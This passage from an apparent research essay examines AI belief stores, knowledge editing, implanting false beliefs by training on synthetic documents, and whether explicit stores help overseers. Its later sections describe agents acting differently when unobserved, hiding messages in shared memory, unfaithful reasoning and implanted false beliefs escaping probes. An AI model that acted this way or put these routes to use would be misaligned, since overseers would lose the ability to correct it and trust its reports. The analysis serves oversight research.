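3. If the answer is still wrong, repeat the swap with invented names that the model can't know from training. If the system now follows the entry, parametric knowledge was probably overriding it. If not, the model may have misread the entry or failed to draw the inference.

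The test should include swaps about facts the model could never have seen and swaps that contradict common knowledge, which are harder. If 300 independent swaps produce no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%, but only for swaps and questions like those in the test. For example, CUPMem would have scored 90% on a test of direct questions and less than 40% on a test of open requests.

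## Whether the model's weights can be brought into line with the store

If a claim has been removed from the store but remains in the model's weights, the model can contradict the store when it answers without a lookup, and sometimes even with one. Developers can edit the weights, train the model on documents that state the new fact, or train a model from the start to get such facts from a database instead of storing them in its weights.

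### Editing one association

Editing methods usually treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the tank", "has the pressure rating" and "60", and try to replace the object. Locate-then-edit methods look for the part of the network that supplies the object and change only that part. ROME, which Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022, works roughly like this:

1. Find a feed-forward layer that matters for the fact, by disrupting the network's activity and checking where restoring it brings back the right answer.
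2. Record the layer's input when the model processes the subject. Call this list of numbers *k*.
3. Search for an output *v* that would make the model state the new object.
4. Change the layer's weight matrix *W* so that it turns *k* into *v*.

The smallest change that achieves the last step is

Δ*W* = (*v* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*k*)

For another input *k*′, this change shifts the layer's output by (*v* − *Wk*) × (*k*ᵀ*k*′) / (*k*ᵀ*k*). The shift is zero only if the change is zero or *k* and *k*′ are perpendicular, so the model's answers about similar tanks may change too. ROME adjusts the formula to protect common inputs. AlphaEdit, a later method, allows only changes that preserve a chosen sample of other knowledge.

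This procedure does not work out what else should change. If an edit gives a country a new head of state, the model should also give a new answer about the head of state's spouse. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) found that prominent methods often fail to update related facts. In *MQuAKE* (2023), nearly all the methods made the model recall real-world edits almost perfectly, but its accuracy on questions that combine several facts fell well below that of the unedited model. Accuracy on these questions improved substantially when the model wrote out its intermediate steps, and fell further as the number of edits grew.

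Even the near-perfect recall was partly a product of the tests. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Mirage of Model Editing* that researchers usually fed the model the correct answer piece by piece during testing, so an early mistake could not affect the rest of the answer. These researchers also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer. Yang and colleagues instead let the model answer freely, using questions that Llama-2-7b-chat had got wrong before editing.

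| Method | Usual test | Free answers |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 95.5% | 58.5% |
| MEMIT (edits many facts at once) | 92.9% | 55.2% |
| WISE (adds a separate memory) | 99.8% | 21.6% |
| GRACE (adds a separate memory) | 98.3% | 1.2% |

WISE and GRACE did badly mainly because the edited models gave the right answer and then added wrong information. The average across six methods was 38.5%, and it dropped to about 10% after 1,000 edits in a row. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) found another weakness by negating the questions. A model edited to give English as someone's language still tended to produce "English" when asked which language was *not* theirs, which suggests the edit had tied the word to the person without regard to meaning.

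*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares editing a model's weights with SCR, a simple method that stores new facts as text and retrieves them. The table shows scores out of 100 for a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, after a series of edits.

| Method | New fact | New fact, reworded question | Unrelated facts | Consequences |
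|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 3 | 3 | 15.5 | 4.4 |
| ROME | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AlphaEdit | 46 | 35 | 8 | 7.6 |
| SCR | 90 | 90 | 15.5 | 45.3 |

AlphaEdit roughly halved the score on unrelated facts, but the unedited model scored only 15.5. AlphaEdit also left mathematical reasoning almost intact after 100 edits, whereas ROME destroyed it. SCR did best throughout, though retrieval slows each answer.

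Ren and colleagues explain the damage by the way a network's internal activity varies. Activity varies widely along some directions and hardly at all along others. If an edit shifts the activity by *c* along a direction, its relative effect is

*R* = √*n* |*c*| / *σ*

where *σ*/√*n* is the typical variation along that direction over *n* inputs. In every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that they list, the largest *σ* was over four million times the smallest, so a shift too small to matter in one direction could swamp the normal activity in another. Ren and colleagues present this as a hypothesis. Larger values of *R* went with worse results for ROME and MEMIT, but they found no significant relationship for AlphaEdit, which therefore needs another explanation.

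Models that reason at length are harder to edit. Ren and colleagues describe edited models that start with the new answer and then reason their way back to the old one. *CRANE* (2026) reports similar conflicts in models that reason about images. It also reports that methods that change the weights deeply enough for an edit to generalize destroy the format of the model's reasoning.

These methods replace one value with another, but claims in a belief store are often withdrawn without being replaced. If an engineer withdraws the rating of 60 and nobody knows the true rating, there is no new value to insert. Training the model to answer "unknown" would add a new response, but the old figure might still affect its calculations.

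### What would count as a correct edit

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that the field lacks a clear standard for success. They list twelve open problems, several of which philosophers already knew from belief revision. For example, if a model learns that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, both men could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, and there is no agreed way to decide how likely each possibility is. Withdrawing a belief often leaves several possibilities open too. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, there are many other places the prime minister might live.

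The right response to an edit depends on the model's other beliefs, so two models could rationally draw different conclusions from the same edit. A typical request, such as "The Space Needle is in London", comes with no source or evidence, and researchers have not settled when a model should accept or resist such a claim. Most benchmarks replace true claims with false ones, but users mainly need to correct errors, which earlier work by Hase and others found harder than introducing them.

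Hase and colleagues also question whether a language model has a single set of beliefs to edit. It may imitate many authors who disagree, so an edit could change what it writes in one role but not in another. Its confidence is also ambiguous, because it can express 80% confidence either by giving an answer a probability of 0.8 or by writing "I am 80% sure". An edit that changes the probability may not change the wording.

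A belief store partly answers this criticism. Its entries have sources and dates, and its recorded reasons link conclusions to the claims that support them. When a claim is withdrawn, a tester can check whether the model has dropped the conclusions linked to it. The standard is as unclear as before for consequences that nobody has recorded.

To obtain an exact standard, Hase and colleagues built a small artificial world. They generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences from Wikidata, a public database, with known dependencies such as that between where people studied and their occupation. They trained a language model with 83 million parameters on these sentences and fitted a Bayesian model, which follows the rules of probability exactly, to the same text. The Bayesian model estimates the probability that a person studied at place *u* by counting sentences:

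P(*u*) = (1 + sentences that name *u*) / (number of possible places + sentences about where the person studied)

It then predicts the person's occupation *o* by adding up over all the places:

P(*o*) = Σ P(*o* | *u*) P(*u*)

Suppose 80% of one school's graduates become architects and 10% of another's do. If an edit raises the probability that someone attended the second school to 0.95, leaving 0.05 for the first, the probability that this person is an architect should be 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.135. The edited language model should assign about the same probability.

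Editing the model's weights did not bring them into line with the store. Hase and colleagues fine-tuned a small part of the weights, and the model then stated the new fact every time. But where the edit should have changed the answer to a dependent question, the model gave the new answer in only 1% of cases. Its answers about other people hardly changed, so the edit left unrelated facts alone but made the model's beliefs inconsistent. The model was small, had not learned what words like "not" mean even before the edit, and underwent only one kind of editing, so larger models may do better. The experiment's lasting contribution is a test in which the right answers are known.

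### Training on documents that assert the fact

Developers can also continue the model's training on text in which the new fact is true, rather than changing a single association. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) tested how deeply a model comes to believe facts implanted this way. A language model first wrote a detailed description of a world in which the fact holds, then 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web documents and trained Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture. The web documents, along with a marker at the start of each synthetic document, kept the model from bringing up the fact too often in answers to unrelated questions.

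Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts, one at a time. Some described plausible recent events, and others made absurd claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. For comparison, they used AlphaEdit and the most effective of 20 persuasive system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation).

To test generality, they gave the model tasks in which the fact mattered only indirectly. One false fact was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The model had to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly ovens wear out. Models that had read the documents generally acted and reasoned as if all but the most absurd implanted facts were true. The prompted models did too, but AlphaEdit often implanted one aspect of a fact without the rest.

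The researchers tested whether prompted and trained models would keep a false claim under pressure. In one test, they told each model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles. In another, a second model spent four turns pointing out contradictions. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while models trained on documents usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the second model. Longer reasoning made little difference. One trained Qwen3-32B model's reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but its final answer was still 450°F. Models kept the absurd facts less consistently. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to find the error in a text.

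Probes of the network's internal activity gave mixed results. Ordinary truth probes, trained on general knowledge, mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the original facts as false. They did the same for prompted models, which stopped asserting the same claims under pressure, so a "true" classification is weak evidence of a stable belief. In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 true and 20 false facts in a smaller model and trained new probes to tell them apart. These probes detected most of the false facts, but missed all of those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about somewhat earlier events. Even a probe that separates true from false may be detecting a quirk of the synthetic documents, which contained unusually many words expressing surprise.

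Most changes to a working store resemble the cases that were easiest to implant, since they concern recent, plausible facts that little in the training data contradicts. But training is a slow way to keep a model's weights in line with a store. At 40,000 documents per fact, a store with 100 changes a day would need four million new documents daily. O'Neill and colleagues also found that training on one fact after another can make a model lose the earlier ones. The stability of implanted beliefs is a drawback when a fact changes again, because a belief that holds up against an opponent's arguments may also be hard to correct when the store is updated. An attacker could use the same method to implant a false belief that the store does not contain, and the probes might not find it.

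### Leaving facts out of the weights

Zhao and colleagues avoid the need for later correction by teaching a model, during its original training, to look facts up. GPT-4o marked the facts in 1,000 documents, and a smaller model trained on these examples marked the facts in about three billion tokens of Wikipedia. This produced a database of 54.6 million facts, each stored as an entity, a relation and a value. In the training text, a sentence about Napoleon's birth contains a query such as "Napoleon, date of birth", followed by the date from the database.

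Training normally adjusts a model to make every token more predictable. The measure of its errors, called the loss, is

Loss = −Σ log P(token | all earlier text)

Zhao and colleagues leave the looked-up values out of this sum. The model learns to write the query and to continue from the value, but it isn't trained to predict the value itself. When the model runs, a program intercepts each query, finds the closest match in the database and inserts the value into the text.

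Zhao and colleagues compared a model of 382 million parameters with an ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same articles. When the models wrote biographies, 32% of the first model's claims were correct, compared with 14% for the ordinary model and 34% for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The first model's general language skills were about the same as the ordinary model's.

An operator makes the model forget facts by deleting their entries from the store. Zhao and colleagues tested this on TOFU, a benchmark with 200 invented authors, by deleting the facts about 5% of them. A statistical test could not distinguish the resulting model from one that had never seen those facts, and the model's other abilities did not suffer. This is a favourable case because no other text mentions the invented authors. A famous person's birthplace may appear in many passages where the annotator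 failed to mark it, and the model would learn it from those.

*Co-LMLM* removes the restriction to entities and relations. Its database holds up to 2.2 billion short passages of text, each linked to a source document. The model searches with a vector, a list of numbers taken from its internal activity, instead of a written query. With 360 million parameters, it answered 21.7% of the questions on SimpleQA, a hard test of factual knowledge, roughly level with GPT-4o-mini and above Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the public leaderboard. On another benchmark, most of its errors came from retrieving the wrong passage, and it seldom misused a fact once it had the right one.

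This design helps an overseer less than its accuracy suggests. People can read what the database returned, but they can no longer read what the model searched for, as they could in the earlier version. The database also stores a separate entry for each marked passage, so a fact that appears in a thousand articles may have a thousand entries, and withdrawing it means finding them all.

Another argument for databases is that a model's weights can store only a limited amount of information. *KARLA* (2026), a system that answers questions from a user's existing knowledge base, cites an estimate that models can store about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a model with 360 million parameters could hold 720 million bits, or about a third of a bit for each of *Co-LMLM*'s 2.2 billion entries. *Search From the Start* (2026) extends the approach to ordinary search and finds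 that the benefits of seeing searches during early training persist through later training.

*Knowledgeless Language Models* (Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that hides names in the training data instead of marking facts. Before training, a program replaces the name of each person, place or organization with a placeholder such as PERSON184, so the model can learn what biographies are like without learning whom they describe. The table compares two models with 1.7 billion parameters, each trained on 20 billion tokens, one with the names and one without.

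| Test | Names kept | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA (facts), no supporting text | 33.8% | 3.7% |
| LAMA, supporting text supplied | 38.9% | 45.6% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 43.1% | 48.3% |

In related tests with retrieved evidence, the model trained without names also declined to answer more often and gave fewer unsupported answers. The first row probably overstates how much knowledge is missing, because the program also hides the names in the questions. The model can't tell who PERSON1 is from such a question, even if its weights contain facts about that person.

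### Knowledge that no entry covers

Each of these approaches leaves factual knowledge in the weights. The program that hides names misses an estimated 10–13% of them. It also leaves in numbers, dates, pronouns that reveal gender, and descriptions that could identify someone, such as "the 44th president". Cohen and colleagues chose not to hide more because that would damage the sentences the model learns grammar from.

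Some of this knowledge stays in the weights by design. Zhao and colleagues move Napoleon's date of birth to the database but leave the model to learn that people have mothers and are born at a particular time and place. Results with the database switched off show how much an otherwise similar model can still do. These scores, out of 100, are for the largest version of *Co-LMLM*.

| Test | Ordinary model | *Co-LMLM* with database | *Co-LMLM* without database |
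|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 1.3 | 21.7 | 0.5 |
| TriviaQA (general trivia) | 18.6 | 36.9 | 9.2 |
| T-REx (completing a factual statement) | 50.5 | 54.5 | 33.3 |
| FactScore (accuracy of biographies) | 11.9 | 33.3 | 16.2 |

Without the database, the model got almost no obscure facts right but still completed a third of the statements correctly, and its biographies were slightly more accurate than the ordinary model's. Some of its correct answers may come from facts stored in its weights, and others are probably good guesses. One T-REx item is "Jaideep Sahni (born 1968) is an Indian …", and the answer is "actor". Anyone who knows what biographies usually contain could guess that without having heard of Sahni.

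The tank example has the same problem. Suppose the store withdraws *p*, but the model has learned from engineering texts that tanks like this one usually run at a pressure of 40. It can still infer that the pressure is 40, and may be right to think this likely. To prevent this, the developers would have to remove its knowledge of tanks, which would make it worse at understanding the inspector's report. Such general knowledge is partly tacit, so nobody could list all of it as entries in the store.

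This also helps to explain why editing and training on documents fail where they do. The inverse-square law of gravity is connected to orbits, tides and much of the rest of physics, so a model changed to contradict it in one place still holds a lot of related knowledge that can lead it back to the law. Moving more knowledge into the database does help. *Co-LMLM* extracted 240 million entries from Wikipedia, compared with 145 million for a rebuilt version of Zhao and colleagues' system, and was more accurate on most tests. But a model always needs some knowledge from outside an entry to interpret it.

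### What developers could promise

The weights therefore cannot be made to agree completely with the store, but developers can measure how far they do agree. A tester can disconnect the store, ask the model about entries that were changed or withdrawn, and count how often it gives the old value, the current value or no value. Answers that give the old value are the concern. The test should include indirect tasks, such as the smart oven example.

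The count should be compared with a baseline for guessing. If tanks of a certain type have one of four ratings, equally often, a model that knows only this will give the withdrawn rating about 25% of the time. A result of 27% would be little evidence that the model remembers the rating, but 80% would be strong evidence. TOFU gets its baseline by training a second model without the facts in question. This is practical for small models, but for a large one the tester would have to measure the baseline on invented tanks of the same type.

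What developers could reasonably promise depends on the kind of claim.

| Kind of claim | Example | What the weights may hold | Possible promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private record | The pump's service date | Nothing, if nobody has trained the model on it | Deleting every copy outside the weights removes it |
| Recent public fact | A revised safety standard | The previous version | A tested rate of agreement after further training |
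| Well-known older fact | The capital of France | The fact and much that depends on it | A tested rate of answers that contradict the store |
| General regularity | Old gauges tend to drift | Part of the model's competence | None for single entries |

The promise about private records is the strongest and covers much of what an agent writes down at work. It fails if the company later trains a model on the agent's logs, because that would put the service date into the weights. The company would therefore also have to promise to keep those logs out of training.

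For the other kinds, the developers would have to measure the rate again after each round of training. Where even a low rate is too high, they can add a program, independent of the weights, that keeps the valve shut unless the agent has just looked up the entries that permit opening it.

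## Whether an explicit store makes a system easier to oversee

Overseers need some way to see what an agent takes to be true, because checking its results is not enough. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), people who review only an agent's outputs don't reliably catch its errors, and testers can't list every possible sequence of actions in advance. A belief store gives overseers something else to check. The argument that it makes a system easier to oversee has four premises:

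1. **Coverage**: the store contains the claims that matter to the system's behaviour.
2. **Meaning**: people can read the entries in the sense in which the system uses them.
3. **Orderly change**: changes follow stated rules and reach whatever depends on the changed entry.
4. **Use**: the neural network acts on the store.

An overseer can predict the system's behaviour from the store only if the premises of coverage, meaning and use hold. Correcting the system by editing an entry also requires orderly change. Each premise can hold for one subject and fail for another. For example, an agent might closely follow its store's entries on pressures but ignore the store when deciding which supervisor to ask.

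### Objections to the premises

A store can't contain everything the system knows, since a model needs a lot of unwritten knowledge just to interpret an entry. But an overseer can settle for a store that covers the specific claims on which an important action depends, such as those a program requires before it lets the agent open a valve. There is also some evidence that important mistakes get written down. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that in failed agent runs, the step people pick as decisive often comes after the wrong belief has appeared in a plan or a fact sheet.

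An entry in plain English can still mislead its reader. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined the long-term memories of two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis. Of the agent proposals that reached the store without any response from the user, 86–100% appeared as confirmed information or as facts about the user. An auditor who read "the user will take the morning flight" would not know that only the agent had suggested it.

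The system can also use a word differently from the people overseeing it. For example, it might treat "the gauge is calibrated" as if it meant only "there is a certificate on file". A tester can check this by describing a case where the certificate is valid but the gauge may no longer be accurate, perhaps because somebody dropped it yesterday. If the system still relies on the gauge, it uses "calibrated" more loosely than an engineer would. This method finds only the differences that somebody thinks to test.

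Orderly change depends on recorded links, and missing links caused most of the unsafe publications when Tether's dependencies arrived in separate sessions. Rechecking everything avoids that problem but takes more resources. No rule for changing entries, however, can undo what the agent has already done outside the store. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents with lasting memory and related topics, of which only 27 deal with rollback. Those 27 include work on restoring an old entry, compensating for a half-finished task, and reversing an outside effect such as a payment, which is the rarest of the three. Restoring a saved state can also cause new harm, because the agent may send the same payment again. This is another reason to record what each entry influenced, since an overseer who finds a false entry can then at least list the actions that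 depended on it.

Models follow a stored entry in some situations and ignore it in others. Ding and colleagues cite a study in which agents violated users' earlier corrections most of the time, even when they had recalled the correction. The study's remedy was to turn corrections into rules that a program checks before the agent may finish a task. This works better for corrections like "never open the valve above 40" than for ones like "be more careful with old gauges", which a program can't easily check.

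### Three proposals that rely on a similar argument

*An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, by David Dalrymple (davidad), is the most ambitious proposal. It separates learning about the world, planning, and acting. AI services would help people build a formal model of the world, and a version-control system would track every edit, who had reviewed it and where reviewers disagreed. A separate planner would produce a policy, and a program would try to prove that the policy meets agreed safety conditions within the model. If this worked, coverage and use would hold by construction, because the model would be the planner's only source of facts.

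The plan depends on a group of people fully understanding a model detailed enough for the purpose, as scientists understand existing science. Davidad admits that this is speculative but finds it much more plausible than eliciting the knowledge in an ordinary trained system. One commenter calls the plan far too ambitious and suggests starting with simulated worlds much simpler than ours. Another objection is that people judge formal statements badly, even ones only a few hundred lines long. The reply is that at least three people have reviewed each of the billions of lines in Google's code. This shows that many people can review a huge text piece by piece, but a reviewer who checks one piece may not see how it interacts with the rest.

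Davidad has since described the draft as largely outdated. Its successor is the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British research funding agency. According to ARIA (2025), the programme stopped investing in specialised AI systems because AI was progressing so fast, and turned to a broader set of mathematical tools for checking AI. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists cybersecurity and microelectronics as likely first applications.

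Joe Carlsmith discusses a less demanding version in an essay on controlling the motivations of AI systems. Developers would keep today's opaque networks but combine them into an agent whose overall reasoning people can read. He compares this to a corporation, where nobody can read the employees' brains but an outsider can follow how the company reaches its decisions if its memos are faithful, meaning they reflect what drives those decisions. A belief store would serve the same purpose in an AI agent as a memo does in the company.

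Carlsmith worries that such designs may not be feasible, because networks may be unable to become highly capable while thinking in terms that people understand. He also worries that they may not be competitive, because developers could get the same ability faster or more cheaply without requiring readable thinking. He guesses that this disadvantage will eventually be significant, and will grow as developers push more of the important thinking into the readable parts. He thinks it may still be worth accepting, at least some of the time.

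The third proposal is Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio is developing at the nonprofit LawZero. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains that language models initially learn to predict the next words of a text, whereas this system learns to predict whether a statement is true. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe three stages:

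1. A program rewrites the training data so that "the inspector reported that the pressure is not 40" is a fact about a report. "The pressure is 40" remains a hypothesis.
2. A network, the Predictor, learns to estimate the probability of any such statement, given the data. Training never rewards it for the effects of its answers.
3. Before the system releases an answer, the Predictor estimates how likely the release is to cause specified harms. If the risk exceeds that of staying silent by more than a set threshold, the system withholds the answer.

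The Predictor doesn't keep a list of beliefs, so an overseer would learn what it believes by asking it for the probability of a statement. This works for any belief that can be put into words, but only if someone thinks to ask. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. They have not yet specified an algorithm for the first stage, and the proof doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. They also note that the wording of a hypothesis doesn't determine its meaning, which has to come from the wider pattern of evidence. In an earlier talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio said that such a system might withhold knowledge but would not lie.

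### How a world model differs from a store of sentences

Unlike a belief store, which lists claims, an explicit world model such as the one davidad proposes describes how one thing affects another. A program can use it to calculate the results of an action. Suppose the pressure is 40 and, according to the model, opening the valve lowers it by 5 to 10 a minute. The program can work out that the pressure will be between 10 and 25 after three minutes. It couldn't do this with the tank store, because the rules there cover only when the valve may be opened.

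The example uses a range because Davidad's model would be a set of probability distributions, wide enough that one of them is hopefully close to reality. A policy would have to perform well under all of them, so a plan for the tank would pass only if it were safe at every rate from 5 to 10 a minute.

World models are harder to read than stores. An auditor can understand the entry "the gauge is calibrated" on its own, but an equation's importance is often clear only when a program runs it with the others. A false entry in a store misleads the system about whatever follows from it, while a world model that leaves out a corroded pipe can support a valid proof that an unsafe plan is safe. But people can compare a world model's predictions with measurements, which may reveal that something is missing. A planner needs both a store and a world model, since the calculation above had to start from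 the claim that the pressure is 40.

### Beliefs that the system never records

Suppose an agent has noticed that nobody inspects the plant on Sundays. Its store has no entry about this, but on Sundays the agent asks to open the valve on weaker evidence than usual. Even if every entry in the store is true, well sourced, up to date and used by the agent, an auditor who read the store would misjudge what the agent will do.

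This can happen without any intention to deceive. Training may have rewarded the agent for finishing tasks quickly, and the agent may have learned when supervisors object without ever putting that into words. But an agent that wanted to hide something could do it the same way, and a tidy store would help it look trustworthy.

Paul Christiano and colleagues called the general problem eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means training an AI system to report honestly what it believes about things that people can't check. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this problem mathematically. In its example, an AI reads weather reports and answers questions about them. The developers can reward correct answers about temperature, which the reports include, but not about sunshine, which nobody measured. The AI might learn to report its own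 best estimate, or it might just as well learn to give whatever answer the evaluators would judge correct.

As long as the evaluators are right, an honest system and one that says what the evaluators believe give the same answers and earn the same rewards. Friedl and colleagues prove that no feedback-based training method that depends only on a system's behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback during training is correct. The theorem doesn't show that dishonest systems are likely, and it doesn't rule out methods that examine the network's internal activity.

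A belief store has the same problem if developers train the model by rewarding entries that reviewers approve. Suppose the tank's gauge sticks at 40 after training, and the system has evidence of this that the reviewers lack. An honest system would record that the gauge is stuck, but one that had learned to write what reviewers would accept would record a pressure of 40. No one could have used their training records to tell the two systems apart.

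The reasons field doesn't solve this, because the model may also give reasons other than its real ones. Carlsmith notes that current models' written reasoning is already often unfaithful. In a 2023 experiment, Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged the examples in a prompt so that the correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, but their explanations didn't mention the pattern. If such a model recorded its reasons in a store, the entry would leave out the pattern that influenced its answer.

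The store itself could also carry hidden messages. Carlsmith warns that the networks within an agent could coordinate by hiding information in a shared memory. Having a program rewrite each entry in standard wording before another network reads it would destroy a code based on word choice, but not one based on which facts the first network recorded.

Three kinds of check can expose unrecorded beliefs or narrow down where they might be.

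| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping an entry and watching for a change | A recorded claim that has no effect | A belief that has no entry to swap |
| Probing the network's internal activity | A claim that the network seems to represent as true but the store lacks | A claim that nobody thought to probe for |
| Predicting actions from the store, then comparing | Behaviour that the entries can't explain | A belief that rarely changes what the agent does |

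The entry swap tests whether the agent uses a stored belief, but it is weak evidence that the store contains all the beliefs the agent acts on. In the Sunday example, changing the calibration entry would change the agent's behaviour as it should. A probe might find the unstored belief that "nobody inspects the plant on Sundays", but an auditor would need to suspect it first. Even a positive reading may show only that the network represents the sentence, not that it acts on it.

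An auditor can compare predictions with actions without any such suspicion. The auditor uses the store to predict when the agent will ask to open the valve, then looks for a pattern in the wrong predictions. If most of them fall on Sundays, something is missing from the store. The missing item may be a belief or a goal, since two agents with the same beliefs can want different things. Rare effects are also easy to miss. If an unrecorded belief changes one decision in 500, an auditor who examines 300 random decisions has about a 55% chance of seeing no affected decisions.

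The three checks miss different problems, so using them together is better than relying on one. All three can fail if a system recognizes tests and behaves differently during them. For the most dangerous actions, limiting what an unrecorded belief can cause is more reliable. If an agent tries to open the valve on a Sunday, for example, a separate program can block it until there is a fresh reading from a second gauge.

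### What auditing looks like in practice

Researchers have studied how to fill stores much more than how to audit them. Ding and colleagues coded each of 435 works by the stage or stages of memory it covers.

| Stage | Works that cover it |
|---|---|
| Retrieving | 269 |
| Writing | 200 |
| Auditing | 88 |
| Forgetting | 66 |
| Rollback | 27 |

The survey's searches targeted topics such as deletion and rollback, so a neutral sample would probably show an even larger gap. However, the share of works that cover auditing, forgetting or rollback rose from 12% to 46% between 2023 and 2026.

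An audit in this sense means working out which entries led to an action. Ding and colleagues point out that this requires the system to have recorded the sources and links when it wrote the entries and when it acted. Suppose a program replaces the certificate, the telemetry and the operator's log with one summary, "the tank pressure is fine", and keeps no links. An auditor can't work backwards from the summary, because the log alone or the telemetry alone could have led to the same words. A language model could write a plausible history of the entry, but that history would be a guess.

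Many stores also lack a visible history. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), which concerns AI companions, observes that systems that let users view stored memories show only the current ones. Users can't see what the system discarded, or whether it ever reinforced an entry.

*Knowing the Store* (Mullick and Tüzün, 2026) tested how much the usefulness of a store's summary depends on what the store records. Language models saw a summary without the store's contents, such as "377 active, 197 superseded, 1 retracted", and some of its field names. They had to judge whether the store held something the agent must no longer use, such as a cancelled trip. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.82 with an accurate summary and 0.71 with one built from the store's own status fields. GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.73 and 0.60. The study used language models and artificial stores,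 but a human auditor with the same faulty summary would lack the same information.

### Whether people find more errors with a store

The most direct test would be to plant errors in a system and compare auditors who can see its belief store with auditors who can't. Nobody seems to have run that experiment with people, but a few studies come close.

In *MemoSync*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 132 people with experience of AI coding tools to build two web applications with an agent over four sessions. A third used an automatic memory that they could view as a summary. Another third used a plain text file that both they and the agent could read and edit. The rest used MemoSync, in which the agent proposes entries for approval, lists the ones it intends to use, and afterwards reports whether it followed them.

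| Memory | How accurately people judged what the agent remembered | Quality of the applications | Times people checked the memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 87.1% | 47.7% | 7.3 |
| Shared text file | 76.2% | 51.1% | 8.7 |
| MemoSync | 93.6% | 59.8% | 70.3 |

The text file was fully readable, yet its users had the least accurate picture of the agent's memory. MemoSync's users checked far more often without reporting a higher workload. All three groups had a store, so the experiment only compares ways of presenting one. The questionnaire that measured accuracy also listed only items that were in the store, so anyone who assumed that the agent remembered everything would have scored 100%.

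A better measure is whether people knew which entries had shaped the code. Zhang and colleagues compared participants' ratings with those of an AI evaluator on a five-point scale. The average difference was 0.19 points with MemoSync, 0.38 with the text file and 0.42 with the automatic memory. Showing people how the agent uses its entries therefore seems to help more than letting them read the entries.

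Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied error-finding directly, though with a list of requirements and assumptions instead of a lasting store. Twelve people judged whether a web-browsing agent had answered questions correctly. With the list, they found errors faster than with the usual display of the agent's steps, but their accuracy hardly improved, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. These effects are uncertain because the sample was so small. Still, false reassurance is a serious risk for belief stores too, since an orderly list of claims can look as if somebody has checked it.

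In an earlier part of the same study, a participant ordered food through the agent, which recorded in its log that it had put three items in the cart. The participant read this and believed it, but the cart contained only two. Reading the log more carefully would not have revealed the mistake, which was visible only in the browser.

AI auditors may benefit more from an explicit store than people do. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a research system that keeps a structured record of where its claims come from. AI auditors identified false claims more accurately from its records than from the notebooks and logs of two other systems, and weaker auditors' accuracy fell the most when the records were less organized. Even the strongest auditor missed errors when the relevant evidence was hard to find. The records came from different systems, so their structure may not explain the whole difference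 in accuracy.

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 72% of failed runs contained evidence against the error before the failure. In 88% of those runs, or about 63% of all failed runs, no agent used it. A person or program therefore has to compare stored evidence with what the agent believes, because storing it is not enough.

### More entries than anyone can read

As a store grows, it quickly becomes impractical to read in full. At ten seconds per entry, reading 10,000 entries would take about 28 hours. Before building MemoSync, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 12 developers, 11 of whom rarely read their agent's instruction file in full once it had grown. One developer in a later trial had a file of more than 2,000 lines.

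An auditor therefore has to choose what to read, and could reasonably read every entry that supports a high-stakes action and a random sample of the rest. MemoSync instead lets the agent suggest which entries matter, which saves time but also gives the agent influence over what its overseer sees. A separate program should draw the random sample. Frequent requests for approval also burden the overseer. In the trial, developers asked the system to stop seeking confirmation for simple instructions. Six of the nine let the agent work for longer stretches as the week went on, so they were watching it less, though they may have had good reason to trust it.

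### Personal data and write access

A store that keeps everything helps auditors but harms privacy. Deleting one personal fact may mean removing it from the original log, summaries, search indexes, saved prompts and every entry derived from it. A program can find those copies only if the store recorded where they came from, so good provenance helps with erasure as well as audit. But Ding and colleagues point out that a log nobody can alter, though ideal for proving what happened, makes it impossible to delete anything on request. Joshi's compromise in Eywa is to require that the system can delete a user's original words, although nobody can edit them.

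After an entry is deleted, the store can keep a marker with the date and reason but none of the content. Entries that depended on the deleted one should lose its support, as if it had been withdrawn. A later auditor would know that the evidence once existed but could not judge its quality.

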